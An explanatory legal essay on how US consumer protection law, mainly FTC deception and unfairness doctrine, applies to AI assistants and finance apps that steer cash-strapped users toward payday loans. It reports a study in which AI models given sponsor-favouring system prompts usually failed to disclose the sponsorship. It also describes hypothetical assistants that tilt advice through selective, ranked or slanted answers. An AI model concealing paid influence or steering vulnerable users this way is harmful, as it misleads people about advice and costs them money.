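# Consumer protection law and AI assistants that steer financially vulnerable users toward high-cost credit

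## How an AI assistant comes to recommend a loan

An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions from the public. It may be a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, or part of a finance app. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and some of them ask it what to do when they run out of money. Some companies that run assistants also take money from lenders. Mortgage brokers and car dealers have long had a financial incentive to send customers to whichever lender pays them most, and a company that runs an assistant can have the same incentive. Steering is moving a person toward a product because it pays the adviser or seller more, when a better one for that person is available.

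Several companies can influence a single answer. The developer trains the model, the operator offers the assistant to the public, and a sponsor may pay to have its product promoted. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT, while a budgeting app usually pays to use another company's model.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal consumer finance law, including a ban on "abusive" practices that Congress added in a 2010 act. State attorneys general sue under their own states' consumer laws and can often sue under the 2010 act too. In the European Union, national consumer and financial authorities handle most enforcement, while the European Commission coordinates them and supervises the largest online platforms directly.

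### The renter who is $500 short

High-cost credit means payday loans, title loans (for which borrowers pledge a car), fee-based cash advances and similar products. Lenders and regulators compare prices by the annual percentage rate (APR), which is the cost of credit as a yearly rate with fees included. High-cost products usually have APRs above 36%, and many are far higher. The CFPB's *Payday Lending Rule FAQs* also give 36% as the threshold for the longer-term loans under that rule. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group opposing an application by the online lender Enova, cited APRs of 229% and 299% disclosed by Enova's CashNetUSA brand.

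Suppose a renter who is $500 short this month asks an assistant for help, and the assistant names a lender that pays for the mention. The lender charges $15 for every $100 borrowed and requires repayment in 14 days. These are ordinary terms for a payday loan, and the fee is at the low end. In a 2019 rule in the Federal Register, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises federal credit unions, put typical payday fees at $15 to $35 per $100.

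At $15 per $100, the fee on a $500 loan is $75, or 15% for 14 days. A year contains about 26.07 14-day periods, so the APR is 15% × 26.07, or 391%. On day 14 the renter owes $575 in one payment. Someone who could not find $500 two weeks earlier may well not have $575 now. Where state law allows it, the lender will offer a renewal, or rollover, in which the renter pays the $75 fee, keeps the $500 for another 14 days and then owes another $75. With four renewals, the renter pays five fees, totaling $375 over 70 days, and still has to repay the original $500.

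Borrowers often renew payday loans. The NCUA relied on a 2009 estimate by the Center for Responsible Lending that 76% of payday loans are rollovers. The estimate is old and comes from a group that campaigns against payday lending, so it is weak evidence for today's exact share.

A federal credit union could offer the same renter a payday alternative loan. The NCUA (2026) has extended the general 18% ceiling on federal credit union loans to September 2027, but it confirmed in its letter to credit unions that they may still charge up to 28% on these small loans. Experian's *What Is a Payday Alternative Loan (PAL)?* lists the other terms: an application fee of at most $20, no rollovers, and, in one version of the loan, up to $2,000 for one to twelve months with no waiting period after joining. At 28%, a $500 loan could be repaid in six monthly payments of about $90.27. The interest is $41.62,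 and the full application fee brings the total charge to $61.62.

| | Payday loan, repaid on day 14 | Payday loan, renewed four times | Credit-union loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total charges | $75 | $375 | about $62 |
| Time to repay | 14 days | 70 days | six months |
| Largest single payment | $575 | $575 | about $90, plus a $20 fee at the start |

If the borrower repays on time, the payday loan costs only $13 more than the credit-union loan. The harm comes from renewals, which are likely because the loan is due in a lump sum, and each renewal adds to the cost.

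The APR is less reliable here than it looks. The CDFI Fund, a US Treasury body that certifies community lenders, notes that the application fee can push a payday alternative loan above 36%. Including the $20 fee raises the yearly rate on the renter's loan from 28% to roughly 43%, because a flat fee adds more to the APR when a loan is small and short. A rule that flagged every loan above 36% would therefore flag the one the renter ought to take, and the CFPB does exempt certain alternative loans from its payday rule.

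The renter also may not be able to get the cheaper loan. Not every federal credit union offers one; the NCUA counted 445 that do so at rates above 15%. The renter would have to find a credit union that does, join it and pass its checks before the rent is due. If no credit union will lend in time, an assistant that names the payday lender may still be giving bad help, since the landlord might have agreed to wait, but it is harder to say that the assistant steered the renter toward a worse loan.

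Lawyers would call the renter financially vulnerable, meaning that lack of money, debt or unstable finances make the renter more likely to accept a bad loan and less able to get out of it. Income alone does not determine vulnerability, since a well-paid person with a frozen bank account and rent due on Friday is in much the same position.

### A labelled ad beside the answer

An advertisement is a message that a seller pays for and that a reader can recognise as the seller's. A recommendation names a product in answer to a question, and advice fits the recommendation to the person's circumstances. These are fairly easy to tell apart on a web page. In a chat, however, the renter has already described the rent, the payday and the bank balance, so a reply that names a single lender will look like advice, whatever the operator calls it.

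Payment for a labelled ad is the easiest to see. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below ChatGPT's response for adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads are selected based on the context and intent of the conversation, the advertiser's text and landing page, and the bids. If users leave personalisation on, the system may also use past chats and memory. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but never see the chats. A lender's ad can therefore reach the renter when they are $500 short, without the lender knowing about the shortfall.

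OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they "run on separate systems from our chat model", and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter a response. This is the company's own description of its design, and it is specific enough to test. Even if it is wholly accurate, the renter may read a sensible answer about credit unions and find a lender's ad directly underneath.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. On 31 August OpenAI announced an annual run rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, from tens of thousands of advertisers. It therefore seemed likely to fall well short of its 2026 forecast, although the ad business was growing fast and was less than 200 days old. Neither the forecast nor the run rate includes a separate figure for what lenders pay.

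*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising. It finds that ad revenue can also finance useful service for people who would get none if the platform relied on subscriptions alone. In the model, a moderate limit on ads can leave consumers better off than either a ban or no limit. The result is theoretical and not specific to borrowers, but it is a reason to hesitate before banning ads outright, because free plans serve people such as renters who cannot spare a subscription fee.

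### Which lenders OpenAI lets in

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, allow approved US advertisers to promote personal loans, credit cards, mortgages, car loans and several other financial products. OpenAI approves these advertisers case by case and may ask for proof of a licence. It accepts ads from companies that refer users to other providers, such as lead generators that sell would-be borrowers' details to lenders, if the companies disclose that role before collecting personal information. It refuses ads for credit repair, debt settlement and "debt assistance services".

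The policy does not mention payday loans or limit the price of credit. A payday lender could apply under "personal loans", and OpenAI could turn it down, but the published wording does not settle whether such a lender qualifies. The ban on debt assistance is worded broadly enough to cover a non-profit debt counsellor. There are decent reasons for the ban, since debt relief attracts many frauds, but under this policy the renter may see an offer of a new loan and no offer of help with existing debt.

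The main protection is that OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations that show a real person's vulnerability, such as "housing instability" or "serious financial hardship". Its systems take into account whether the subject is central to the conversation and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive situation, so a passing reference may not be enough to keep ads out. If the renter writes that eviction is a week away, no ad should appear. But if the renter, with the same need, asks only for the quickest way to borrow $500, the message discloses no hardship and an approved lender's ad could well run. People who are embarrassed about money tend to write the second kind of message.

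OpenAI has loosened these rules since publishing them in March 2026. In April it stopped blocking ads by default in medical, legal and financial advice. In May it opened the pilot to more financial brands, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. An OpenAI spokesperson, Taya Christianson, told the publication that ads in these advice conversations would remain limited, and gave the example of an acceptable ad for a budgeting tool shown in response to a broad money question. In July OpenAI clarified which financial products and countries were eligible and added a section of rules for advertisers. In November it added detail to the rules on advertisers and placement.

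Not all of OpenAI's public statements reflected the change. In August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported that the February launch announcement still said ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics", although OpenAI had updated that post three times. The same article reported a test by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, in which about 26% of 50,006 commercial prompts returned an ad. Those prompts were shopping questions, so the figure does not show how often someone in financial trouble sees a loan offer.

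### A sponsor in the instructions

An operator can also have the assistant promote a sponsor in its answers. Every assistant works from a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. A budgeting app could add a line telling the model to mention a certain lender whenever a user needs cash. The renter would see an ordinary reply, with no sponsorship label unless the operator added one.

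Ji and colleagues name selection, ranking and framing as ways that sponsorship can tilt a recommendation. In the renter's case, the assistant might leave out the credit union (selection), list it second (ranking), or describe the payday loan as fast and simple and the credit union as slow (framing), which is true but incomplete. A reader could check any of these replies and find no false statements.

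OpenAI's commitment on answers rules this out for advertisers in ChatGPT. It does not bind the many other companies that build assistants on someone else's model and write their own instructions. Researchers have tested how models behave under such instructions.

### Credit Karma inside ChatGPT

Loan offers can also reach users through an app inside the chat, such as Credit Karma, a comparison service that earns referral fees from lenders. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership worth more than $100 million with Credit Karma's owner, the software company Intuit. Intuit will spend the money on using OpenAI's models, and the deal also brought its apps into ChatGPT. Intuit has since made the Credit Karma app available to all logged-in US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Members connect their accounts and shop in the chat for credit cards and loans "that truly fit their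 needs" and that they are more likely to get.

The last part is a real benefit, because a declined application wastes time the renter does not have, and Credit Karma knows more about a member's credit than ChatGPT does. But for people with poor credit, the offer most likely to be approved is often not the cheapest, because the lenders most willing to approve them tend to charge the most. Neither company's announcement mentions what a lender pays when a member takes its loan, or whether the payment affects which offers appear first.

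OpenAI's ad policy does not settle this either. It covers ads, and an offer inside an app is something the user has asked for. The policy keeps ads away from serious financial hardship but states no similar rule for a loan that Credit Karma suggests, even though the renter would see an ad and a loan suggestion in the same window.

### When the assistant belongs to the seller

Some finance apps recommend loans without involving a general-purpose assistant. Bright Money, a US app, markets itself as "The world's first AI Loan Assistant". It builds plans for paying off debt and also passes users to outside firms for cash advances of up to $750 and loans of up to $10,000. On its loans page, the company says that it is a marketplace, that the lenders set the terms and that it may receive compensation if a user goes ahead. Users can see the loan offers without buying its premium membership, which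 costs $14 a month.

That page invites users to choose "the best offer customized to your situation", but its small print states that listing a product is not an endorsement or recommendation by Bright. This may confuse users who expect a loan assistant to recommend loans. The payment disclosure at the bottom of the page gives no amounts, and the renter cannot tell whether the debt plan and the loan offer come from the same calculation.

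Cleo goes further by selling its own product. In its app listing, Cleo calls itself "An AI money coach you can actually talk to", claims more than 8 million users and offers cash advances of $20 to $250 with no interest. Users repay within 3 to 14 days. The company earns its money from subscriptions, which cost $1.99 to $14.99 a month, and from express fees of $3.99 to $14.99 for same-day delivery. Users can avoid the express fee by waiting a few days, but few people who want an advance can wait. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that most users chose the fast option and that express fees at times made up more than a third of Cleo's annual revenue.

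The complaint also puts the typical advance on the cheaper plan at under $45. A $3.99 express fee on $45 borrowed for 14 days is equivalent to an annual rate of about 231%, before any subscription fee. A single $3.99 fee is still less than most overdraft fees. But an advance would hardly help the renter, because Cleo limits first-time users to $100, which leaves $400 of the rent to find. The FTC sued over Cleo's promises about how much money users would get and how quickly, and over how hard it was to cancel. Cleo agreed to pay $17 million to settle.

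## The view that deception law already covers paid recommendations

FTC officials and many state attorneys general hold that existing law covers an AI assistant that recommends a lender in exchange for payment. In their view, a company is not exempt just because software wrote the recommendation, and the authorities can sue companies that mislead people, one case at a time. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, said much the same. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and California issued advisories in 2024 and 2025, respectively, reminding companies that state consumer laws apply to AI.

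The FTC's current leaders are friendlier to the AI industry, but they still pursue deception cases. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, told advertising lawyers that "for any new marketplace, addressing deception is critical to fostering broad adoption", though he was giving a personal view (*Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, 2026). FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in April 2026 that the agency's AI cases help the market grow by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception", according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

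Mufarrige also opposes "sweeping, economy-wide rules" and supports narrow ones only where strong evidence shows a clearly defined market failure. The FTC is considering such rules for rental fees and subscriptions. That leaves lawsuits for AI advice, and the practical case for relying on them is decent. The ban on deception can reach a practice nobody had thought of when Congress passed it, and a detailed rule about chatbots might be out of date before it took effect.

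### The three-part test

Congress banned deceptive practices in the FTC Act but did not define them. In a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) drew from its decided cases a test that it still uses. A practice is deceptive if the company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to find an actual victim or prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

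A message can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable people, even if others understand it correctly. But a company is not liable for every silly misreading, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

If a practice mainly affects a particular group, or a company aims it at one, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC's examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, but people short of money could well qualify too. A company that sets up its budgeting app to mention a lender whenever a user needs cash is aiming the practice at them. A renter facing eviction may put too much faith in a promise of cash by tonight, just as a seriously ill person may in a promised cure.

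This rule is of limited help to the renter because it changes whose understanding counts but still requires the message to mislead. Deception law does not help someone who fully understands a payday loan, including its price, but takes it anyway because they desperately need $500.

Silence can also deceive if it makes something else misleading. In *Peacock Buick*, a 1975 case about a car dealer, the FTC held that buyers of nearly new used cars at close to list price would assume that the cars had been used normally, so the dealer had to reveal any earlier use that might have damaged them. In *Leonard Porter*, a year later, the FTC dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that tourists thought Alaska Natives had made them. The FTC warned in the 1983 letter that "not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit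 consumers". Whether an assistant deceives people by naming a lender without mentioning payment therefore depends largely on what they assume. The FTC can sometimes presume what people assume, but at other times it needs surveys or testimony.

A company might defend a recommendation as an opinion. The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if consumers understand where they come from, but it will act on an opinion that misrepresents its basis, and it usually treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. If a fee decided which lender the assistant named, and the renter took the answer for a judgement about the renter's finances, the opinion misrepresented its basis. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can honestly hold an opinion. It is harder to decide whether the assistant counts as an expert, though a company that sells it as a money coach would have difficulty denying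 that it does.

### Ads that do not look like ads

The FTC has dealt with disguised advertising since the 1960s. One of its first targets was a newspaper column that described local restaurants as a reporter might, although the restaurants were advertising in it. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), adopted in December 2015, applies the same reasoning to digital media. A paid message is deceptive if its format leads people to think it is independent, impartial or from someone other than the advertiser, and this is likely to affect what they do. The FTC can object to the format even when every statement about the product is true.

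Search engines are the nearest comparison. FTC staff told them in 2002, and again in 2013, that people expect results to be ranked by relevance on impartial criteria. A search engine that sells a higher place in its results must therefore disclose the payment clearly, even if it never promised to be impartial. The same argument applies to an assistant with little change. It may be stronger, because a person searching the web can compare a page of results, while the renter may get a single name.

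An operator would reply that the FTC based this expectation on people's long experience of search engines. It would add that expectations about assistants are still forming, and that users who have seen ads in ChatGPT may come to suspect that any recommendation is paid for. This argument has some force, and evidence about what users believe could settle it, but it is harder to make for an operator that has told users its answers are independent.

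The FTC's Endorsement Guides, as quoted in the 2015 policy, provide a second basis for this view. They call for clear disclosure when a seller has a connection with an endorser that people would not expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. The FTC brought a case against the home security firm ADT because the firm's hired spokespeople appeared on television and radio as impartial expert reviewers. The renter is in much the same position as ADT's audience, hearing an apparently knowledgeable source praise a product with no sign that the seller is paying.

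A disclosure has to be noticeable and simply worded, and it has to come with the message it corrects. The FTC applied this idea in the 1970s to encyclopedia salespeople who got into people's homes by posing as researchers. It ordered them to show a card stating their purpose before they went in. By the same reasoning, a lender's website cannot make up for a hidden payment by disclosing it after the renter has clicked through.

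### LendEDU and the other loan cases

LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans, personal loans and other financial products, and it called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased". According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), lenders that paid got higher rankings, more stars and better positions in its tables, and LendEDU added or removed companies based on payment. The FTC also alleged that staff, relatives and associates had written or made up 90% of LendEDU's 126 reviews on Trustpilot.

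The FTC's settlement with LendEDU is the best precedent for paid steering by an assistant. The FTC objected that payments had changed the order of LendEDU's list and that LendEDU had told readers otherwise. It did not have to prove that any recommended loan was bad. The settlement, which lasts 20 years, bans that falsehood and requires LendEDU to disclose how payment influences its content. An order covering a budgeting app's assistant could use nearly the same wording.

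However, LendEDU had expressly promised objectivity, which an assistant that simply names a lender does not do. To apply deception law to such an assistant, the FTC would have to combine the LendEDU case with its position on search results. That seems reasonable, but LendEDU settled, so no court has tested even the FTC's argument against LendEDU.

The other loan cases resemble steering less closely. ITMedia ran hundreds of websites, including badcreditloans.com, that offered to connect people with "trusted lenders". The FTC alleged that ITMedia sold 84% of the applications it had collected since January 2016 to marketers, debt-relief and credit-repair sellers, and companies that resold the data, rather than to lenders. A company whose assistant gathers a renter's details to "find a loan" and passes them to whoever pays would face the same charge.

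LendingClub, an online lender, advertised loans with "no hidden fees" but, the FTC alleged, deducted hundreds or even thousands of dollars from them. Before the case settled, the court found that LendingClub had told applicants their loans were "on the way" when it knew that many would never get one. An assistant that misstates the price of a loan or the odds of approval is in a similar legal position.

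The cash-advance apps usually delivered less money than they promised. Brigit offered "instant" advances of up to $250 to people who paid $9.99 a month. According to FTC figures reported in Kelley Drye's *FTC Alleges FinTech Provider Engaged in Dark Patterns, Concealed Fees*, about 1% of customers got the $250, and about 20% got no advance at all. FloatMe, according to the FTC, claimed without any basis that an algorithm would raise customers' limits. The FTC made similar allegations in its 2024 complaint against Dave, which advertised advances of up to $500, and in its case against Cleo.

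| Company | What the FTC said was deceptive | Payment | Main terms of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendEDU | Paid rankings presented as unbiased | $350,000 | Disclose how payment influences content |
| ITMedia | Loan applications sold to non-lenders | $1.5 million | Restrict sales of personal data and screen the buyers |
| LendingClub | Hidden fees and false news of approval | $18 million | State upfront fees and the amount the borrower will receive |
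| Brigit | Size, speed and cost of advances | $18 million | Stop the false promises and make cancellation simple |
| FloatMe | Size of advances and the role of an algorithm | $3 million | Stop deceptive marketing, including claims about AI, and set up a fair lending program |

FloatMe's order also requires the company to keep records of its consumer tests, including A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users and compares the results. Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Settles with Subscription-Based Business for Alleged Discriminatory & Deceptive Practices* (2024) describes this requirement as apparently a first for the FTC. A similar order could matter for assistants, because a company that tests several wordings of a loan suggestion and adopts the one that sells the most loans would have to keep records of those tests.

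In all these cases, the FTC's deception claims concerned what the companies had told people, not whether the product suited the customer. The cases were also slow. LendEDU had been operating since 2014 by the time the FTC announced its complaint in 2020, and ITMedia, which settled in 2022, had been in business since at least 2012. Among the cash-advance companies, Brigit settled in 2023, yet the FTC was making much the same allegations against Cleo in 2025. This suggests that a settlement does not always deter other companies, although supporters of case-by-case enforcement can argue that each one warns the rest of the industry.

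The current FTC has acted against paid steering in at least one other market. In February 2026 it settled with Express Scripts, which manages drug benefits for employers and insurers. According to Mufarrige, the company must disclose its payments to consultants and brokers who also work for employers, which should limit their ability to "steer" those employers to costlier plans. The complaint relied largely on the FTC's separate power over unfair practices, so the case is not a precedent on deception. But the remedy addresses the same conflict of interest that arises when a lender pays a budgeting app.

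### What the renter could have been told

The budgeting app with a lender in its system prompt is the easiest case. A reasonable person short of money would take an unlabelled mention of the lender as the assistant's own choice among those available. Many would look at other options if they knew the lender had paid for the mention, and with a fee of $75 every 14 days, it would be hard to call the payment immaterial. The FTC could demand the system prompt and the contract with the lender, which would show whether the lender had paid for the mention.

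An operator cannot rely on the model to disclose that a recommendation is sponsored. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated flight bookings in which the system prompt favoured certain airlines. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 usually failed to disclose the sponsorship, and the researchers warned that this could break the rules on deception. The FTC does not have to prove intent, so an operator would have no defence in never having asked the model to hide anything.

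A line about "partners" in the terms of service would also do little to defend the app against a deception claim. The FTC has long held that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression. The buyers in *Peacock Buick* had signed contracts stating that they did not need credit insurance to get financing, but salespeople's statements led some of them to ignore the warning. A fluent assistant could likewise lead the renter to ignore a disclosure accepted months ago.

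The labelled ad beneath a ChatGPT answer is a much weaker case. The renter can see that it is an ad, and the FTC would have to show that a significant minority of reasonable users do not realize this. The ad's position might help the FTC a little. The 1983 letter cites a Listerine label that implied the mouthwash could treat colds and sore throats by mentioning them directly after a claim about killing germs. Similarly, if ChatGPT tells the renter that a small loan might bridge the gap and a lender's ad comes next, some users may think the answer endorses the lender. The FTC could argue this, but it would need evidence.

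OpenAI faces a greater risk from its own statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. That statement is an express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The claim protects OpenAI as long as it is true. If advertisers' money began to affect the answers, OpenAI would be in LendEDU's position, with a far larger audience.

Credit Karma's loan offers inside ChatGPT fall between these cases. The user has opened a comparison service, and many people know that such services earn money from lenders. Others may think they are still getting ChatGPT's view. A company lawyer would call Credit Karma's promise of loans "that truly fit their needs" harmless sales talk. But if lenders' fees affect the order of the offers, the promise starts to resemble LendEDU's claim to be "unbiased". The FTC would have to establish how Credit Karma ranks loans and what users see about lenders'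 payments before they choose. It has already brought a case against the company over "pre-approved" credit offers.

When the assistant belongs to the seller, users can usually tell who is behind the recommendation. Few people would be surprised that Cleo's assistant suggests a Cleo advance, which leaves the FTC to challenge false statements about the advance's amount, speed and cost. Bright Money is more exposed to a deception claim, because its small print contradicts its invitation to choose "the best offer". A court might well decide that a reasonable borrower would believe the invitation and never read the small print.

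### Where the theory runs out

Suppose the budgeting app adds a clear "Sponsored" label before the lender's name. If the renter notices and understands the label, they are no longer deceived about the source, and the purpose of deception law is met. But the loan still costs 391% a year, the answer still omits the credit union, and the renter may still take the wrong loan. The FTC could argue that the format overwhelms the label. In the restaurant case, it warned that an ad can copy an article so exactly that the word "advertisement" becomes meaningless, and the same might be true of a label on a sponsored sentence in the middle of personal advice. That argument depends on evidence about how people read labels in a chat.

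The FTC would also find it hard to challenge answers that are true but selective. "This is the best option for you" implies a comparison, and the FTC could show that nobody made one, but "This lender can pay you $500 today" implies very little. If the company hid a payment for the recommendation, the FTC can challenge that. If the company disclosed the payment, or is openly selling its own loan, the FTC has to argue that leaving out the credit union was deceptive, and a seller has no general duty to advertise its rivals. In such cases the FTC considers how important the missing information is, whether people can find it elsewhere and how familiar they are with the product. A payday alternative loan is important to the renter and not widely known, which helps the FTC's case, but anyone can look it up, which hurts it.

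Deception law is harder to apply when nobody paid for the bias. A model might favour payday lenders because it was trained on web pages full of their marketing. There is then no payment to disclose, and the operator may not know the bias exists, but the user loses as much money as under a paid arrangement.

The FTC could still bring a deception case under its rules on evidence for advertising. Under those rules, an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and the claim is deceptive if the advertiser has none. An operator that advertises "impartial loan advice" without ever testing its assistant's loan advice could therefore face a case even if it takes no money from lenders. Deception law probably does not cover an operator that promises nothing, though the FTC might still argue that the practice is unfair.

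### Why the AI cases have been about marketing

The FTC has already used deception law against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, in what lawyers call "AI-washing" cases. DLA Piper counted 13 between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) describes several. One company sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers. Another, Click Profit, promised thousands of dollars a month from AI-run online shops, and a fifth of its customers earned nothing. In the May 2026 case, three marketing firms claimed to have an AI tool that listened to conversations through smart devices, but they were allegedly reselling email lists.

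None of these cases concerned an assistant's advice to a person with a money problem. Even the case against Cleo, which Mufarrige listed among the FTC's AI actions, was not based on what the "money coach" told people to do.

Advertising is easier to prosecute than an assistant's advice because everyone sees the same words, and investigators can compare them with the company's records. Workado, for example, advertised an AI-writing detector as 98.3% accurate, but according to the FTC, its internal tests found 53.2% accuracy on non-academic text. An assistant's advice is private and changes with the wording of the question. One bad reply proves little, so the FTC would need to collect many conversations or obtain the system prompt.

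The FTC has moved in the same direction. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. It decided that the original complaint had not shown that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that particular customers would use the tool to deceive. A complaint that a model could be used to steer borrowers would probably fail for the same reason.

The budgeting app differs from Rytr because it communicates directly with the renter and takes the lender's money. The lender could also be liable if it wrote a misleading script for the app's system prompt. That would be similar to the May 2026 case, in which the FTC charged the two smaller firms with supplying the misleading sales material that the third one used.

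If a finance app advertised its assistant as unbiased but used a system prompt that favoured a paying lender, the FTC could allege both AI-washing and the kind of deception it alleged in LendEDU in one complaint. The FTC would have to prove what users assumed if the app made no claim about bias.

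## The view that US law already reaches manipulative design

Some regulators and legal scholars argue that a company can break the law by how it arranges a choice, even if every statement it makes is true. They rely on the FTC's power over unfair practices, which does not require a falsehood. Deception law offers the renter little if the budgeting app labels the lender as a sponsor, gives the correct price and makes no false statement. In their view, the app could still break the law if it puts the lender first, returns to it after the renter has moved on, adds a one-tap button for it and leaves the credit union to the last line.

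### The unfairness test

The FTC used its power over unfair practices broadly in the 1970s, and its plan to restrict television advertising to children caused a backlash in Congress. The agency narrowed its reading of that power in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote the core of the statement into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may consider public policy, but not as its main ground, so it could not ban a practice simply because it thinks payday lending is bad for society. The CFPB applies essentially the same test under the 2010 act.

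According to the 1980 statement, the FTC uses its unfairness authority against sellers who create or exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", not to correct unwise purchases. One of the statement's examples is a repairer who, perhaps without telling any lies, takes an appliance apart for inspection and refuses to put it back together until the owner signs a service contract.

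In 1984, the FTC used its unfairness authority to ban several terms from consumer credit contracts, including some that let lenders claim a borrower's household goods or wages. Borrowers could read these terms before signing, but the FTC still found them unfair, partly because borrowers could not realistically bargain over them and often defaulted because of events outside their control, such as losing a job. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1985. The decision helps the renter because it shows that disclosure does not always make a loan practice fair, though it concerned what the contracts contained and not how borrowers came to choose them.

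### Could the renter have asked a second question?

If the renter renews the payday loan four times, it costs about $313 more than the credit-union loan. That is a substantial injury to someone who was $500 short. Even the $13 difference for a renter who repays on time could count, because the FTC can add up small losses across many people. Causation is harder to prove, because some renters would have taken the payday loan however the app presented it and others could not have joined a credit union in time. Researchers also disagree about how much harm payday loans do overall.

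The operator's best defence is that the renter could have typed "Is there anything cheaper?" In *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC* (1988), a federal appeals court said consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to prevent it. The renter plainly had the means, since asking is free and takes five seconds.

Other decisions support the operator. In *Davis v. HSBC* (2012), another appeals court applied the FTC's test to a credit card whose advertisements had not mentioned an annual fee. The customer had accepted the terms online without reading them, and the court held that he could reasonably have avoided the fee. A payday lender likewise must disclose the 391% APR before the renter signs. When the CFPB withdrew the central part of its 2017 payday rule in 2020, it reasoned that borrowers can avoid the harm if they understand the general risk, even if they cannot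 predict how long they will stay in debt.

These are serious difficulties, but the renter can learn from the APR only that this loan is expensive, not that a 28% loan exists. Someone who asks for ways to find $500 and gets one lender's name may well assume the assistant has already looked for cheaper options.

The operator also controls the answer to the second question. If the system prompt instructs the model to return to the sponsor, or to stress how slow credit unions are, asking again may not help. Investigators could test this by sending the second question in many conversations. The operator has a good defence if the credit union appears in nearly every answer, but if it rarely appears, the renter could not have avoided the harm just by asking.

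The benefits are easier to assess if the FTC challenges the arrangement of the answer rather than the loan itself. A payday loan may keep the renter housed, but the renter could still take it if the app showed the credit union beside it. The operator would therefore need to identify some benefit from burying the cheaper option. Brevity might justify leaving out the tenth-best loan, but hardly the cheapest. A better argument is that if lenders pay less when a cheaper rival appears next to them, the operator may have to start charging users. Ji and colleagues' model suggests that some people would then lose a useful service.

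### From the dark-patterns report to Amazon Prime

A dark pattern is an interface or conversation design that leads people to choices they would not otherwise make. *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, an FTC staff report published in September 2022, describes designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or undermine privacy choices. Its examples include supposedly neutral comparison sites that rank companies by how much those companies pay them. The report is non-binding guidance. No general federal statute bans dark patterns by name, so the FTC has to treat each design as deceptive, unfair or a breach of some narrower law.

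The Credit Karma case is the closest to loan advice. From February 2018 to April 2021, the company told many members that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards and other products. For many of these offers, the card companies rejected almost a third of applicants. Applying also put a "hard inquiry" on people's credit reports, which often lowered their scores. The FTC (2022) alleged that Credit Karma had learned from A/B tests that more people clicked on "pre-approved" than on a claim that they had "excellent" odds. So the company had measured the misleading word's effect before relying on it. Its training materials for customer service staff listed complaints from declined applicants as a common problem.

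The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2023), contains a single count of deception. The FTC called the design a dark pattern but did not need unfairness law because Credit Karma's claim was false. Credit Karma paid $3 million and must keep records of its consumer research and A/B tests. The company disputed the allegations and denied using dark patterns, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Finalizes Consent Order Requiring Credit Karma to Pay $3M*.

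The FTC used its authority over unfair practices against Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite. In the first count, according to an analysis on JD Supra, the FTC alleged that charging people without their express informed consent was unfair. Fortnite's confusing button layout led players to buy things with a single press, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, and the FTC barred it from charging people through dark patterns.

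A separate complaint against Epic is more useful for the renter's case because it concerned a default setting. Fortnite connected children with strangers and left voice and text chat on by default. The Justice Department alleged that this caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. Epic eventually added a switch to turn voice chat off, but the FTC said it was hard to find. An operator whose assistant mentions credit unions only when asked similarly leaves users to find the alternative themselves. The comparison is imperfect because Epic's users included many children and the renter is an adult.

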